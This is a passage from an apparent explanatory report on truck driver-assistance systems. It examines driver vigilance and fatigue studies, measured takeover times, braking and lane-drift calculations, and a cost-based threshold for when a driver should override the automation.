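Interlocks can mislead drivers, who may assume that the system is safe to use whenever it can be engaged. Being able to engage it shows only that the truck has passed the checks its makers built in. A truck with a tall load could pass all of these checks at the top of a steep, windy descent, and the driver would still have to decide to leave the system off.

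## Attention, fatigue and the share of manual driving

A driver who knows all the truck's limits must still be paying attention when the truck reaches one, perhaps after eight hours without a problem.

### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

Suppose a truck makes a mistake that needs correcting once every 100 hours, and its driver supervises it for ten hours a day. On average, the driver will have to act once every two working weeks, without knowing which day. Psychologists call the ability to stay ready for rare events vigilance, and it tends to decline the longer a person watches.

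In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton measured this decline in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes while participants watched for hazards. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding and stressful, even though they had little to do. In a follow-up simulator study, drivers detected at best about 88% of hazards even in the first ten minutes, according to Rice Magazine.

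The signal detection measures used earlier for car owners' beliefs can also distinguish a tiring supervisor who gets worse at telling hazards from harmless traffic from one who changes how readily they respond to anything. Either may happen, and Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, found both changes in an experiment on assisted car driving. They concluded that watching wears attention down and is also dull enough for people to stop trying.

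The driver also loses information when the system takes over the steering and pedals. Someone driving manually feels the wheel pull in a gust, notices when the brakes need a harder push, and uses this feedback to guide the next movement. When the system is driving, the driver can still see the road but is no longer part of this loop of action and feedback, which is why researchers describe the driver as "out of the loop". On taking the wheel, the driver has to relearn how the truck is handling, which makes the takeover longer.

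In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including situations nobody could program for. Automation also takes away the routine work that kept operators' skills fresh, so they are out of practice when they have to handle the hardest situations. This problem grows as automation improves, because operators take over less often. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Truck drivers also have less time to respond than many plant operators, who may have minutes to work out what has gone wrong.

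### Tired from effort, tired from monotony

Driver assistance does not affect every kind of fatigue in the same way. *The Effect of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Fatigue Levels* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a common classification with three types. Active fatigue comes from effort, such as steering through dense traffic in poor visibility. Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do on a predictable road. Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep, or from being awake at hours when the driver would normally be asleep.

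Assistance should reduce active fatigue because the system does most of the steering and speed control, but it may increase passive fatigue for the same reason. It cannot make up for lost sleep. The overall effect probably depends on the trip. With assistance, a driver could be fresher after a day of heavy traffic but sleepier after three hours on an empty motorway at night.

In *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on assisted cars, McWilliams and Ward (2021) use "underload" to mean that a driver has too little to do. They are most concerned about cases where the car fails to respond to a critical situation and an underloaded driver must handle it alone.

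### Three drivers and 868 ramps

The most detailed evidence from trucks concerns motorway ramps. In *The Effect of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Truck Drivers' Defensive Driving*, Huang, Wang and colleagues followed three professional drivers on an 802-kilometre freight route from Suzhou to Xiaogan in China. All three were men in their forties who had used driver assistance for more than two years. The system kept their 18-metre, 31.75-tonne truck in its lane and at a distance from other vehicles, and changed lanes when the driver used the indicator.

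In late 2023, each driver made two round trips, at least five days apart. On each trip he drove one way by hand and the other way with assistance, and the researchers varied the order. The drives averaged 10.8 hours and started at about 7:30 on weekday mornings.

The researchers identified 868 occasions when the truck approached a ramp joining from the right. They defined defensive behaviour as changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down, or only preparing to act, by putting a foot on a pedal or a hand on the indicator lever. Drivers behaved defensively on 531 of these occasions (61%), including 295 when they only prepared to act.

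| Comparison | Odds of defensive behaviour multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance instead of manual driving, empty ramp | 8.25 | 5.42 to 12.56 |
| Vehicle on the ramp instead of empty ramp, manual driving | 27.94 | 20.67 to 37.77 |
| Vehicle on the ramp instead of empty ramp, assistance | 4.14 | 3.22 to 5.33 |
| Each extra percentage point of eye closure | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
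| Each extra hour of driving | 1.05 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 8.25 does not mean "eight times as often". Suppose, for illustration, that a driver steering by hand responded at 25% of empty ramps. His odds of responding would be one to three. Multiplying them by 8.25 gives odds of 2.75 to one, or a response at 73% of ramps, which is about three times as often.

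Assistance made no significant difference when a vehicle was on the ramp. The odds ratio calculated from the table is about 1.2 (8.25 × 4.14 ÷ 27.94), where 1 means no difference. Drivers steering by hand mostly waited until they saw a vehicle, while drivers using assistance often got ready before there was anything to respond to.

Huang and colleagues suggest that assistance left drivers with more attention to spare, or that drivers did not trust the system to handle a merge. Much of what the assisted drivers did was preparation, and the way the researchers counted it could also account for a good part of the 8.25. A driver using assistance can rest his feet on the floor, so putting one back on a pedal counts as preparing. A driver steering by hand usually has a foot on the accelerator already, so he may be just as alert without making any movement for the cameras to record.

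Drowsiness reduced defensive behaviour both with and without assistance. It was measured by eye closure, the share of the previous minute in which the driver's eyes were more than 80% shut. Each extra percentage point multiplied the odds of defensive behaviour by 0.77, so five extra points would multiply them by 0.77⁵, or about 0.27. Drowsiness had almost no correlation with hours driven, so drivers can't rely on the clock to tell when they are drowsy.

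Drivers became slightly more likely to respond as the day went on, perhaps because they knew they were tiring and took more care. With assistance, the odds that their response was to slow down rose by 70% each hour, and the odds that it was to change lanes fell by 19%. In manual driving, the odds of slowing down rose by 32% and the odds of changing lanes fell by 7%. Slowing down may have been the cautious choice, but it also takes less effort than checking the mirrors and finding a gap. Drivers also responded later in the approach as the hours passed in manual driving, but not with assistance.

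With only three drivers, the experiment can show that a long day of supervising does not inevitably make an experienced driver passive, but not how most truck drivers behave. The 868 ramps came from only 12 drives, and the statistical method needs far more than three people to give reliable confidence intervals, so the ones in the table are probably too narrow. Choosing drivers with two years' experience left out beginners, and perhaps also people who had tried assistance and coped badly with it. The researchers did not measure the speed of the merging vehicles, which would have helped to show whether a response was necessary. PlusAI, the system's developer, supported the experiment.

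### Signs of fatigue on the same route

The fatigue study by Huang, Xie and colleagues appears to use the same drives, since the truck, the route, the driving times, and the number and average age of the drivers all match. It therefore adds new measurements of the same three people but doesn't independently confirm the ramp results. Three of its six authors worked for the system's developer. *The Influence of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Fatigue Development*, a chapter by Huang, Wang and He (2025), seems to report the same experiment, as does a short English account from 2024 with almost the same title.

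Each hour, the drivers rated their sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). With assistance, their ratings were 1.05 points lower on average. They also blinked less often, their eyes were closed for less of the time and their pupils were wider.

The drivers' sleepiness ratings rose by 0.29 points an hour with or without assistance. At that rate, the 1.05-point reduction with assistance suggests that it offset the sleepiness from about 3.6 hours of driving. This estimate does not justify adding 3.6 hours to a shift, because it is an average from three drivers who still became sleepier all day.

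Every two hours, an experimenter sounded a 95-decibel beep twice, and the driver pressed a button as quickly as he could. When drivers steered by hand, their reactions slowed by 0.032 seconds every two hours, which adds up to 0.13 seconds over eight hours, or about three metres at 90 km/h. With assistance, reactions did not slow significantly. The researchers acknowledge that drivers using assistance had their hands freer to press the button. The beep was also much easier to notice than a truck drifting slowly towards an old lane marking.

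For the eye and heart measurements, the researchers assumed that drivers were alert during the first hour and measured later changes from there. But in simulator work they cite, Vogelpohl and colleagues saw marked signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes of automated driving, compared with about 40 minutes of manual driving. If supervising made the truck drivers drowsy just as quickly, the first-hour baseline would hide it. The drivers' hearts beat 7% faster with assistance, which the researchers took as a sign of less fatigue, but it could equally be a sign of the stress that people in the car simulator reported while supervising. These objections do not apply to the sleepiness ratings, though the drivers knew which mode they were rating.

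Heavy Duty Trucking's *Chinese Autonomous-Tech Company Shares Self-Driving Truck Data* reports that Inceptio and a team of academics monitored 134 trips covering nearly 120,000 kilometres, or about 900 kilometres a trip. They found 35% less "physiological fatigue" and 11% less "psychological fatigue" than among conventional truck drivers. This agrees in direction with the three-driver study, but the percentages are hard to interpret because the article does not explain how either kind of fatigue was measured, or whether the conventional drivers had similar routes and hours.

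### Why studies of car drivers disagree

In simulators, car drivers have generally become sleepier when supervising than when driving. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) had 59 people drive by hand for about 48 minutes and supervise a self-driving car for another 48. Afterwards, they rated themselves 1.2 to 1.5 points sleepier when supervising than when driving, on the same scale on which the truck drivers were about one point less sleepy.

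The drivers' eye movements were consistent with their sleepiness ratings. One group averaged 14.5 slow, rolling eye movements, a sign of falling asleep, while supervising and 5.0 while driving manually. Another group, who listened to music of their choice, still felt sleepier after supervising, but a reaction test no longer showed more lapses of attention.

Several differences could explain the conflict. Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and Flynn-Evans and colleagues' participants never had to take control, so they had little reason to stay awake. Cabrall (2016) found that simulator and on-road experiments differed greatly in the instructions participants received and the conditions they faced.

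Studies of cars on real roads have had more mixed results. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, lent cars with assisted driving to people who had never used it. At first, drivers paid more attention to the road with assistance than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention while using it had dropped on the simpler of two motorway routes. Videos of their ordinary commutes showed no effect of assistance on fatigue. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, followed 120 car drivers for four weeks each and found that assistance was unrelated to how often they did other things at the wheel or to the rate of crashes and near-crashes. There were only 71 crashes and near-crashes, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

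Simulators can't be the whole explanation, however, because on real roads, too, car drivers' responses in a detection task have worsened faster with driver assistance than in manual driving.

Huang and colleagues suggest that professional drivers feel more responsible and so keep watching. This is plausible but untested, because no one has put truck drivers and car drivers through the same experiment. Steering a heavy truck for ten hours is also hard work, so assistance may spare a truck driver more effort than it spares a car driver on a 48-minute drive.

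The truck drivers also had more to keep them awake. An experimenter rode with them, asked them every hour how sleepy they were and sounded the beeps. The drivers could smoke, play music and stop at service areas. They set off in the morning, whereas Flynn-Evans and colleagues' participants had been sleeping only about six hours a night. A driver alone in the cab at 3 a.m. has no experimenter interrupting and may respond more like the people in the simulator.

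Most importantly, people in the studies had to notice different things. Drivers can see a ramp coming and know from experience what might happen there, whereas *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* tested whether people could pick out rare and unpredictable hazards. No one tested whether the three truck drivers would notice their own system making an error. The simulator evidence is still the better guide on that question, despite coming from cars, and it gives reason to expect drivers to miss more errors as the hours pass.

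### When to drive by hand

A driver should take manual control before conditions exceed the system's limits, as the last section explained. Drowsiness is a harder case. Manual driving can relieve passive fatigue by giving the driver something to do, but it does not make up for lost sleep. Flynn-Evans and colleagues describe supervision as "unmasking" sleepiness that is already there, which suggests that manual driving partly hides it.

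If the driver nods off for a few seconds with the system on, the truck will probably stay in its lane, whereas under manual control it may leave the road. But a driver who feels protected may keep going, as the drowsy car driver in Sweden did, and be asleep when the system makes an error. The right response to drowsiness is to stop at the next safe place and sleep, whether the driver or the system steers the truck there.

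Another idea is for the driver to take over for planned stretches in good conditions, to stay alert and keep in practice. No study described here tested this in trucks. Mishler and Chen found that occasional breaks with a task unrelated to driving reduced the decline in vigilance, while a driving-related task helped less. This gives some support for stopping to rest, since the driver of a moving assisted truck can't safely do something else. It gives less support for manual stretches as a way to restore attention, though the driving-related task was not the same as taking over the wheel.

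Drivers may also perform worse for a short time after returning to manual driving. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that car drivers in simulators have driven worse, responded later and swerved more aggressively just after a period of automation, especially a long one. Experiments outside simulators have not confirmed effects that severe. Still, a quiet, straight road is a better place to start driving manually than the approach to a junction.

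Maintaining skill is the better argument for manual driving, but drivers already practise some skills more than others. In the fatigue study, assistance was on for 96.59% of the motorway distance, leaving about 27 kilometres of manual motorway driving a day. Shuangying Li, the Inceptio driver described earlier, also drove little by hand, but still left the depot and merged onto the expressway manually. A driver like Li practises manoeuvring every working day but may go weeks without holding a loaded truck steady in a crosswind. A planned stretch of manual driving on a breezy afternoon, with moderate traffic and a secure load, would provide that practice.

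Restoring an hour of ordinary driving would not prepare a truck driver for an emergency. Most truck drivers never practise swerving around a stopped car at 90 km/h, with or without assistance. The studies described here also do not show how quickly truck drivers lose everyday skills. The two Chinese experiments compared single days, so they could not detect a gradual loss over several years.

A safety driver cannot always choose to drive manually, because taking over for practice interrupts the test that the company is paying for. The driver may need to practise on separate trips.

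### One driver instead of two

If drivers tire less, fleets have a strong financial reason to employ fewer of them. Ryan Fisher reports on the trade site EVMagz that Inceptio's system adds about 100,000 yuan (US$14,000) to the price of a truck and cuts fuel use by only about 3%. Inceptio claims labour savings of 20% to 50%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

The published examples are hard to check. Fisher says the Nanchang–Shanghai route went from four drivers to one, "cutting labor needs by 50%", but that is a cut of 75%. He also doesn't explain how one truck carries the freight of two, since assistance does not make a truck faster or larger. Some of the saving may come from rescheduling that was possible without assistance. Fisher also reports that drivers' rest schedules improved on the Guangzhou–Luohe route, but the fleet had introduced a relay there, which can shorten each driver's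 turn at the wheel with or without assistance.

When two drivers share a truck, one can sleep in the bunk while the other drives. A drowsy driver working alone has no one to hand over to and has to stop the truck, possibly missing a delivery time. An assistance system can steer in place of the second driver, but it cannot monitor itself for errors while the driver rests.

The evidence doesn't cover longer shifts. The drives in the Chinese experiments lasted no more than 11.4 hours, began in the morning and came in pairs at least five days apart, so they didn't test the thirteenth hour, night driving or a fifth working day in a row. Huang and colleagues themselves say more research is needed on whether drivers using assistance should be allowed to drive longer, and by how much. If a fleet lengthened shifts until assisted drivers ended the day as tired as they did without assistance, it would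 lose the safety benefit of reducing their fatigue.

A fleet can have few accidents even if its drivers are becoming less attentive, because an accident usually requires the system to make an error and the driver to miss it. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the driver misses one in ten. An error then goes uncorrected every 10,000 hours. If longer shifts cause the driver to miss one in five, an error goes uncorrected every 5,000 hours. The fleet might still have fewer accidents than it did with manual driving, so its managers might not notice that the longer shifts had doubled the risk from system errors.

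United States rules do not give drivers extra hours for using assistance. They limit driving time to 11 hours and define it as all time at the controls of a truck in operation, so hours spent supervising count in full. China requires at least 20 minutes' rest after four hours of continuous driving, which includes driving with assistance. A fleet that wants to use assistance to reduce fatigue can keep working hours the same so that its drivers finish the day less tired.

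## How long it takes to regain control

Suppose a Level 3 truck issues a takeover request while its driver is doing paperwork. The driver has to notice the request, look up at the road, and get their hands on the wheel and feet near the pedals. They then have to work out what is happening, choose what to do and do it. Even after the driver first moves the wheel or a pedal, the truck may take a while to run steadily again.

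These stages overlap and can come in a different order. A driver may grab the wheel while still reading the dashboard, or steer before knowing what went wrong. A published "takeover time" therefore means little unless the reader knows which stage it ends at.

### Where researchers stop the clock

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject, with examples mainly from passenger cars. The international standard ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for example on touching the wheel or pressing a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

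If a driver looks up after 0.5 seconds, touches the wheel after 0.8, presses a button after 2.5 and brakes after 3, different researchers could report the takeover time as 0.8, 2.5 or 3 seconds. A truck doing 29 m/s (65 mph) travels 64 metres in the 2.2 seconds between the shortest and longest of those times.

Liang and colleagues prefer to measure the time to the driver's first deliberate input, because the time drivers need to get their hands on the wheel hardly changes between situations and seems to be largely a reflex. The first input is a better sign of thought, but a steering threshold of 2 degrees can't distinguish a decision from a startled tug at the wheel.

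### Twenty drivers on a test track

The best measurements from a real truck come from the German test track where Lotz and colleagues ran their prototype Level 3 Mercedes. They recruited 27 professional drivers and analysed 20, excluding the others mainly because the eye-tracker recordings would not synchronise with the truck's data. The drivers went round a 12.3-kilometre oval at about 90 km/h, among other vehicles. They steered through the steep curves themselves, but on the straights the system drove and they could play a geography quiz on a tablet fixed to the console.

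The truck signalled the drivers to take over in three situations. Before each curve, a yellow warning counted down from ten seconds. A red warning could appear anywhere on a straight, with nothing visibly wrong. In the critical case, the red warning came as the system suddenly turned the steering wheel about 19 degrees to the right, shifting the truck sideways by about 20 centimetres.

The researchers timed the first look through the windscreen, the first touch of the wheel, and the first input, which they defined as moving a pedal by more than 5% or applying more than 1 newton metre to the wheel. One newton metre is a light pull, about what half a kilogram hanging from the rim would exert. The table gives average times in seconds for takeovers during the main part of the drive, counting only those that began with the driver's hands off the wheel.

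| Situation | Takeovers | Eyes on road | Hands on wheel | First input | Slowest first input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow warning | 67 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| Red warning | 53 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 2.31 |
| Red warning with swerve | 42 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.58 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.81 seconds for the swerve. In every case, the driver had touched the wheel and made a first input within 2.4 seconds. The average times for looking at the road are short partly because many drivers were already looking there, as in 33 of the 67 yellow warnings.

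During the swerves, drivers made their first input an average of 0.14 seconds after their hands reached the wheel, compared with about half a second after a yellow warning. Nobody can check two mirrors and choose a path in 0.14 seconds. The researchers suggest that drivers reacted instinctively to the feeling of being pushed sideways, and they caution that a quicker first reaction does not mean quicker planning.

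In an earlier simulator study by the same team, truck drivers made 755 urgent takeovers and took 1.35 seconds on average to make their first input. Lotz and colleagues say that 99.7% of these times fell between 0 and 2.82 seconds. The upper figure is exactly the average plus three standard deviations, so it seems to have been calculated by assuming a symmetrical bell curve. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. A calculation that assumes a bell curve can underestimate the slowest ones.

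Conditions on the test track favoured quick responses. The drivers had practised seven takeovers before the main part and knew another warning could come at any moment. The drive lasted about 45 minutes, and they drove manually in every curve, so the researchers thought monotony was unlikely to have caused fatigue, though they did not measure fatigue. Playing the quiz did not significantly affect the first input, but drivers could put it aside whenever they expected a warning.

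The road also stayed clear, so no driver had to steer around anything. The researchers could not report how well drivers steered after taking over, because the truck could not measure its position precisely enough. They conclude that the times are probably about as short as they can be, and that long automated drives or heavier distraction would very likely lengthen them. Two of the three researchers worked for Daimler, the truck's maker, but that conclusion does not favour its product.

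### When drivers take their time

Response times to an alarm show how fast drivers can move when told to hurry, but for a planned handover, a truck maker needs to know how long they take when nobody rushes them. *Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021) reports an experiment on this with 22 truck drivers in a moving simulator.

The drivers sat in the second truck of a platoon, a group of electronically linked trucks that drive close together. Their truck followed the first automatically at 80 km/h, about 18 metres behind, and needed no supervision. On one drive they watched the road for four minutes. On others they spent eight minutes either holding a tablet or keeping their eyes closed. Then a message and a sound prompted them to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel whenever they felt ready.

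Zhang used video to split each takeover at the moment the driver's hand began to move towards the wheel. The table gives the averages in seconds.

| Before the request | Until the hand moved | From there to the button | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.78 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| Holding a tablet | 0.91 | 4.61 | 5.53 |
| Eyes closed | 1.89 | 3.53 | 5.42 |

Drivers with a tablet began to move almost as soon as those watching the road, but then had to find somewhere to put it. Two of them also had to put on or take off their glasses. Six of those with closed eyes had leaned back and needed to adjust the seat first. One seemed to have fallen asleep and looked confused for the first few seconds. Across all the drives, 95% of takeovers were complete within 8.5 seconds, and the longest took 11.3 seconds.

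In a second experiment, with different truck drivers, the tablet was fixed to the console. These drivers took over about 2.8 seconds sooner than those who had held a tablet, even though their on-screen task was more demanding. A truck travelling at 80 km/h covers 62 metres in that time. Fitting a tablet holder in the cab is a cheap way to avoid this delay.

The drivers who were already watching the road took 2.45 seconds to press the button, whereas those on the test track touched the wheel in about 0.7 seconds. Most of that difference is probably because the first group was in no hurry and was timed until they pressed a button. A maker that used the test-track figures to time planned handovers would force drivers to rush each one.

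### Are truck drivers faster than car drivers?

Lotz and colleagues suggested that professional experience could explain why their truck drivers reacted faster than the car drivers in other studies. Zhang made a fairer comparison by testing 18 ordinary car drivers in the same simulator, fitted with a car body. The car drivers needed 2.66 seconds when watching the road, 4.43 with a tablet and 4.26 with their eyes closed. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. With a tablet or closed eyes, the truck drivers tended to be slower, perhaps because they were older on average and sat in a larger cab.

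Experience may have helped truck drivers react faster once they had taken over. On some drives, the vehicle ahead braked three seconds after the driver took over. Truck drivers who had been using the tablet braked 1.03 seconds after the vehicle's brake lights came on, compared with 1.86 seconds for car drivers. The situations differed, because the car drivers were travelling at 100 km/h instead of 80. Still, multiplying car figures by a fixed "truck factor" could be misleading, because truck drivers may be slower at one stage and faster at another.

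Car studies are far more common, and their results vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 520 average takeover times from the literature, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. They also averaged 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, reported by four manufacturers, and got 1.14 seconds. The people in those vehicles were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the shorter figure is little help in estimating how long a driver doing paperwork would need.

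Traffic accounts for some of the variation in takeover time. In one of the car experiments in the review, younger drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study that was not about trucks, found a similar pattern. The type of hazard affected takeovers more than whether drivers were talking or doing a memory task. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for a pedestrian than for a crash scene blocking the road, probably because a pedestrian may walk on, stop or turn back, so the driver has to keep revising the plan. These results do not contradict the long delays with a hand-held tablet, because someone who is talking still has free hands and can look at the road.

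### Why fast hands prove so little

Understanding the scene is harder for a driver than putting their hands back on the wheel, because it requires knowing what is ahead, whether the next lane is free and whether anything is about to enter it. A driver can locate a car with one glance in a mirror, but needs a longer look or a second one to judge how fast it is approaching.

On the test track, every driver touched the wheel within 1.65 seconds of a yellow warning, but the slowest took 2.28 seconds to first look at the road. Lotz and colleagues explain that some drivers were reading the instrument display with their hands already on the wheel. If the researchers had timed only the hands, those drivers would have appeared ready before they had looked outside.

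Times are much longer in studies that try to measure understanding. Zhang cites an experiment by Lu, Coster and De Winter in which people watching video clips of traffic needed up to 20 seconds to grasp the situation. That was a laboratory task, and a driver can brake for a lorry straight ahead without understanding the whole situation. In a car simulator study by Gold and colleagues, distracted drivers who had seven seconds before an obstacle checked their mirrors less and made riskier evasive manoeuvres than people who had been driving by hand throughout.

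Drivers also need time to steady the truck after taking over. In Zhang's first experiment, they wandered most in their lane during the first ten seconds, and their steering and speed became steady within about 20 seconds. They kept widening the gap to the truck ahead for about a minute and a half. Much of this was a sensible correction, since the platooning system had left them uncomfortably close to that truck.

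In Zhang's second experiment, the truck ahead began to brake on some drives the moment the driver pressed the button. One driver, who had been resting with closed eyes, braked too late and hit it, even though the takeover was already complete by the usual measure. In the first experiment, the truck ahead began to brake three seconds after the button press, and nobody crashed. But none of those drivers had just had their eyes closed, so the extra three seconds may not be why they avoided a crash.

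Even a long warning does not guarantee good steering afterwards, as the errors at the roadworks in Richardson and colleagues' truck simulator showed.

### Seventy metres before anything happens

At 29 m/s, a truck travels about 70 metres during a 2.4-second delay, before the driver has done anything to slow it. Braking to a stop then takes another 93 metres on the dry road assumed earlier and 168 on the wet one, for totals of 163 and 238 metres. Both totals exceed the 152-metre range of the Bendix radar, even though these drivers were rested, practised and waiting for a warning.

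Researchers usually state the warning they give as the time until the vehicle would reach the obstacle at its present speed. The car studies in the review by Liang and colleagues recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, and seven seconds is a common choice. But the driver's real time budget ends earlier, at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash:

time left to start braking = T − v/2a

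Here T is the warning time, v is the truck's speed and a is its deceleration. At 29 m/s, v/(2a) is 3.2 seconds on the dry road and 5.8 seconds on the wet one.

| Warning before the obstacle | Time left to start braking, dry road | Time left to start braking, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.8 s | none |
| 7 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 10 s | 6.8 s | 4.2 s |
| 15 s | 11.8 s | 9.2 s |

With seven seconds' warning on a wet road, the driver has to be braking fully within 1.2 seconds. Drivers on the test track took about that long on average to make their first input, and even a light touch on a pedal counted. A driver who needs 5.5 seconds to put away a tablet would be more than four seconds late. Steering around the obstacle can leave more time, but only if the next lane is free and the driver has had time to check.

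A warning that gives nearly every driver enough time would have to come very early. Of the unhurried platoon drivers, 95% pressed the button within 8.5 seconds. Allowing that long on a wet road means warning the driver 14.3 seconds before the obstacle, or about 415 metres away. Drivers would hurry in an emergency, so they would probably need less warning. Even so, neither of the truck radars described earlier reaches more than 251 metres, so a warning at 415 metres has to come from a map, a traffic report or another vehicle.

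Liang and colleagues propose that a system should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. When they compared the recommended warnings with the takeover times in those car studies, the buffer averaged 6.0 seconds and the takeover 2.65 seconds. A truck on the wet road would need 5.8 seconds just to brake, so a buffer copied from cars would leave almost no margin.

They also argue that warnings can come too early, because drivers may take them for false alarms or find them inefficient. They hypothesize that outcomes first improve and then worsen as drivers get more warning, but they give no numbers. For trucks, a warning that comes too late is currently the bigger danger.

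### One second to the lane marking

Steering errors leave less time than obstacles do. Assume a truck 2.6 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.66 metres (12 feet) wide, which leaves 0.53 metres on each side. If the truck points one degree away from the direction of the lane, it moves sideways at

29 m/s × sin 1° = 0.51 m/s

and its front corner reaches the lane marking in about one second. One degree is hard to see from the cab. An error of half a degree would give the driver about two seconds.

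After 0.84 seconds, the average time drivers took to make a first input in the test-track swerves, the truck would still be about 10 centimetres inside the lane. After 1.58 seconds, the slowest time, it would be 27 centimetres over the line. In both cases it would keep drifting until the driver had straightened it. A real drift might also be harder to notice. On the test track, the driver got an alarm and felt a push, but a truck moving steadily at a slight angle produces neither. A driver with both hands on the wheel and eyes on the road at least doesn't lose time looking up and reaching for the wheel.

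If the system keeps turning the wheel, the truck moves sideways faster and faster. At 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the figure used earlier for the TuSimple crash, it reaches the lane marking in 0.65 seconds, before most drivers with their hands in their lap would have begun to steer.

### Who can catch which failure

A driver who is not watching can deal with a limit that the truck detects well in advance, such as the end of the motorway or roadworks on the map. Fifteen seconds would be enough for most of the drivers in these experiments to start braking, provided they were awake. It may not be enough to change lanes in dense traffic, so a planned handover should come earlier. None of these experiments properly tested drivers who had been asleep.

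Some failures trigger no warning, but the driver can see the hazard for several seconds, as when old lane markings lead towards a barrier or the sensors miss a stopped lorry. Only a driver who is already watching the road can catch these. At 29 m/s, a driver who sees cones 200 metres ahead has 6.9 seconds before reaching them, which is enough to brake or steer even on a wet road if the driver starts promptly. Watching does not guarantee success, though, as the crashes on the Swedish test track showed.

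Other failures happen too fast even for an attentive driver, so when trucks follow each other at very short gaps, the automated system has to do the braking. Zhang describes a Japanese experiment with trucks driving 10 metres apart at 80 km/h, a gap of 0.45 seconds. The drivers were told to brake as soon as the brake lights ahead came on, and they took about 0.6 seconds. In that time their truck covered more than 13 metres, so it could avoid a crash only by braking harder than the truck in front.

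The truck also needs a way to detect a hard steering fault at motorway speed and cancel the command itself. Limiting how sharply the software can steer would give the driver more time, but cutting the sideways acceleration to a quarter would only double the time to the lane marking, from 0.65 to 1.3 seconds. That is longer than the average time to first input during the test-track swerves, but shorter than the slowest. The limit would also leave the truck unable to steer itself round the tighter motorway bends.

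## When to override: late, needless and wrong interventions

A driver who is watching the road and has a few seconds to spare still has to decide whether to step in. Suppose a car is drifting towards the truck's lane and the truck hasn't slowed down. The software may be about to brake, or it may have failed to detect the car. The driver has to choose before finding out which is true, and the choice can turn out in four ways.

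| | The truck would have coped | The truck was failing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver overrides | Needless override | Needed and made |
| Driver leaves it alone | Correctly withheld | Needed and missed |

In a fifth case, the driver is right to override but does it badly, for example by swerving into a car alongside.

"Failing" here means that the truck is heading for harm the driver could prevent, whoever caused the danger. In May 2022, a lorry moved into the lane of a Waymo test truck near Ennis, Texas. The test truck's safety driver told police that the lorry kept coming and forced her truck off the road, according to *Behind the scenes of Waymo's worst automated truck crash*. In such a situation, the driver has to judge whether she can do better than the software, even if the software has made no mistake.

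### How sure does the driver have to be?

Let p be the probability that the truck is failing. Cf is the cost of a needless override and Cm the cost of a missed one, each compared with making the right choice. Overriding costs (1 − p) × Cf on average, and leaving the truck alone costs p × Cm. Overriding is therefore better when

p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cf

which rearranges to

p > Cf/(Cf + Cm)

Suppose a needless override does 5 units of harm, through a little lost time and some risk to the traffic behind, and failing to make a necessary one does 100. Overriding then does less harm on average whenever the chance that it is needed is above 5/105, or about 5%.

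Suppose the truck is failing in ten of 1,000 situations like the drifting car. A worrying cue, such as the truck holding its speed, appears in nine of the ten failures and in 99 of the 990 normal cases. The truck is therefore failing in nine of the 108 cases where the cue appears, or about 8%. That is above the threshold, so the driver should override every time the cue appears, although eleven of every twelve overrides will be needless.

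A driver who has learned how late this truck normally brakes for such cars will worry less often. If the cue appears in only 2% of normal cases, the truck is failing in about 31% of the cases where the cue appears. This driver still catches nine failures, but overrides the truck about 29 times instead of 108.

This knowledge matters more as trucks improve. If the truck fails in only one situation in 1,000, the first driver's cue correctly signals a failure 0.9% of the time, and the better-informed driver's cue does so 4.3% of the time. Both figures are below the threshold for intervening, so neither driver should intervene, and both will miss the rare failure. To catch it, they need either a clearer cue or a response that does less harm when it is needless.

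All these figures are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, Ding, Hu and colleagues chose the penalties themselves. They showed 30 people 240 clips each of a simulated self-driving car nearing a hazard, and gave them six seconds per clip to say whether they trusted the car to get through. Trusting the car earned 10 points if it succeeded and lost 10 if it failed. Distrusting it earned 5 points if it failed and nothing if it succeeded. A needless "distrust" therefore scored 10 points less than the right answer and a misplaced "trust" scored 15 less, which puts the threshold for distrusting the car at a 40% chance of failure.

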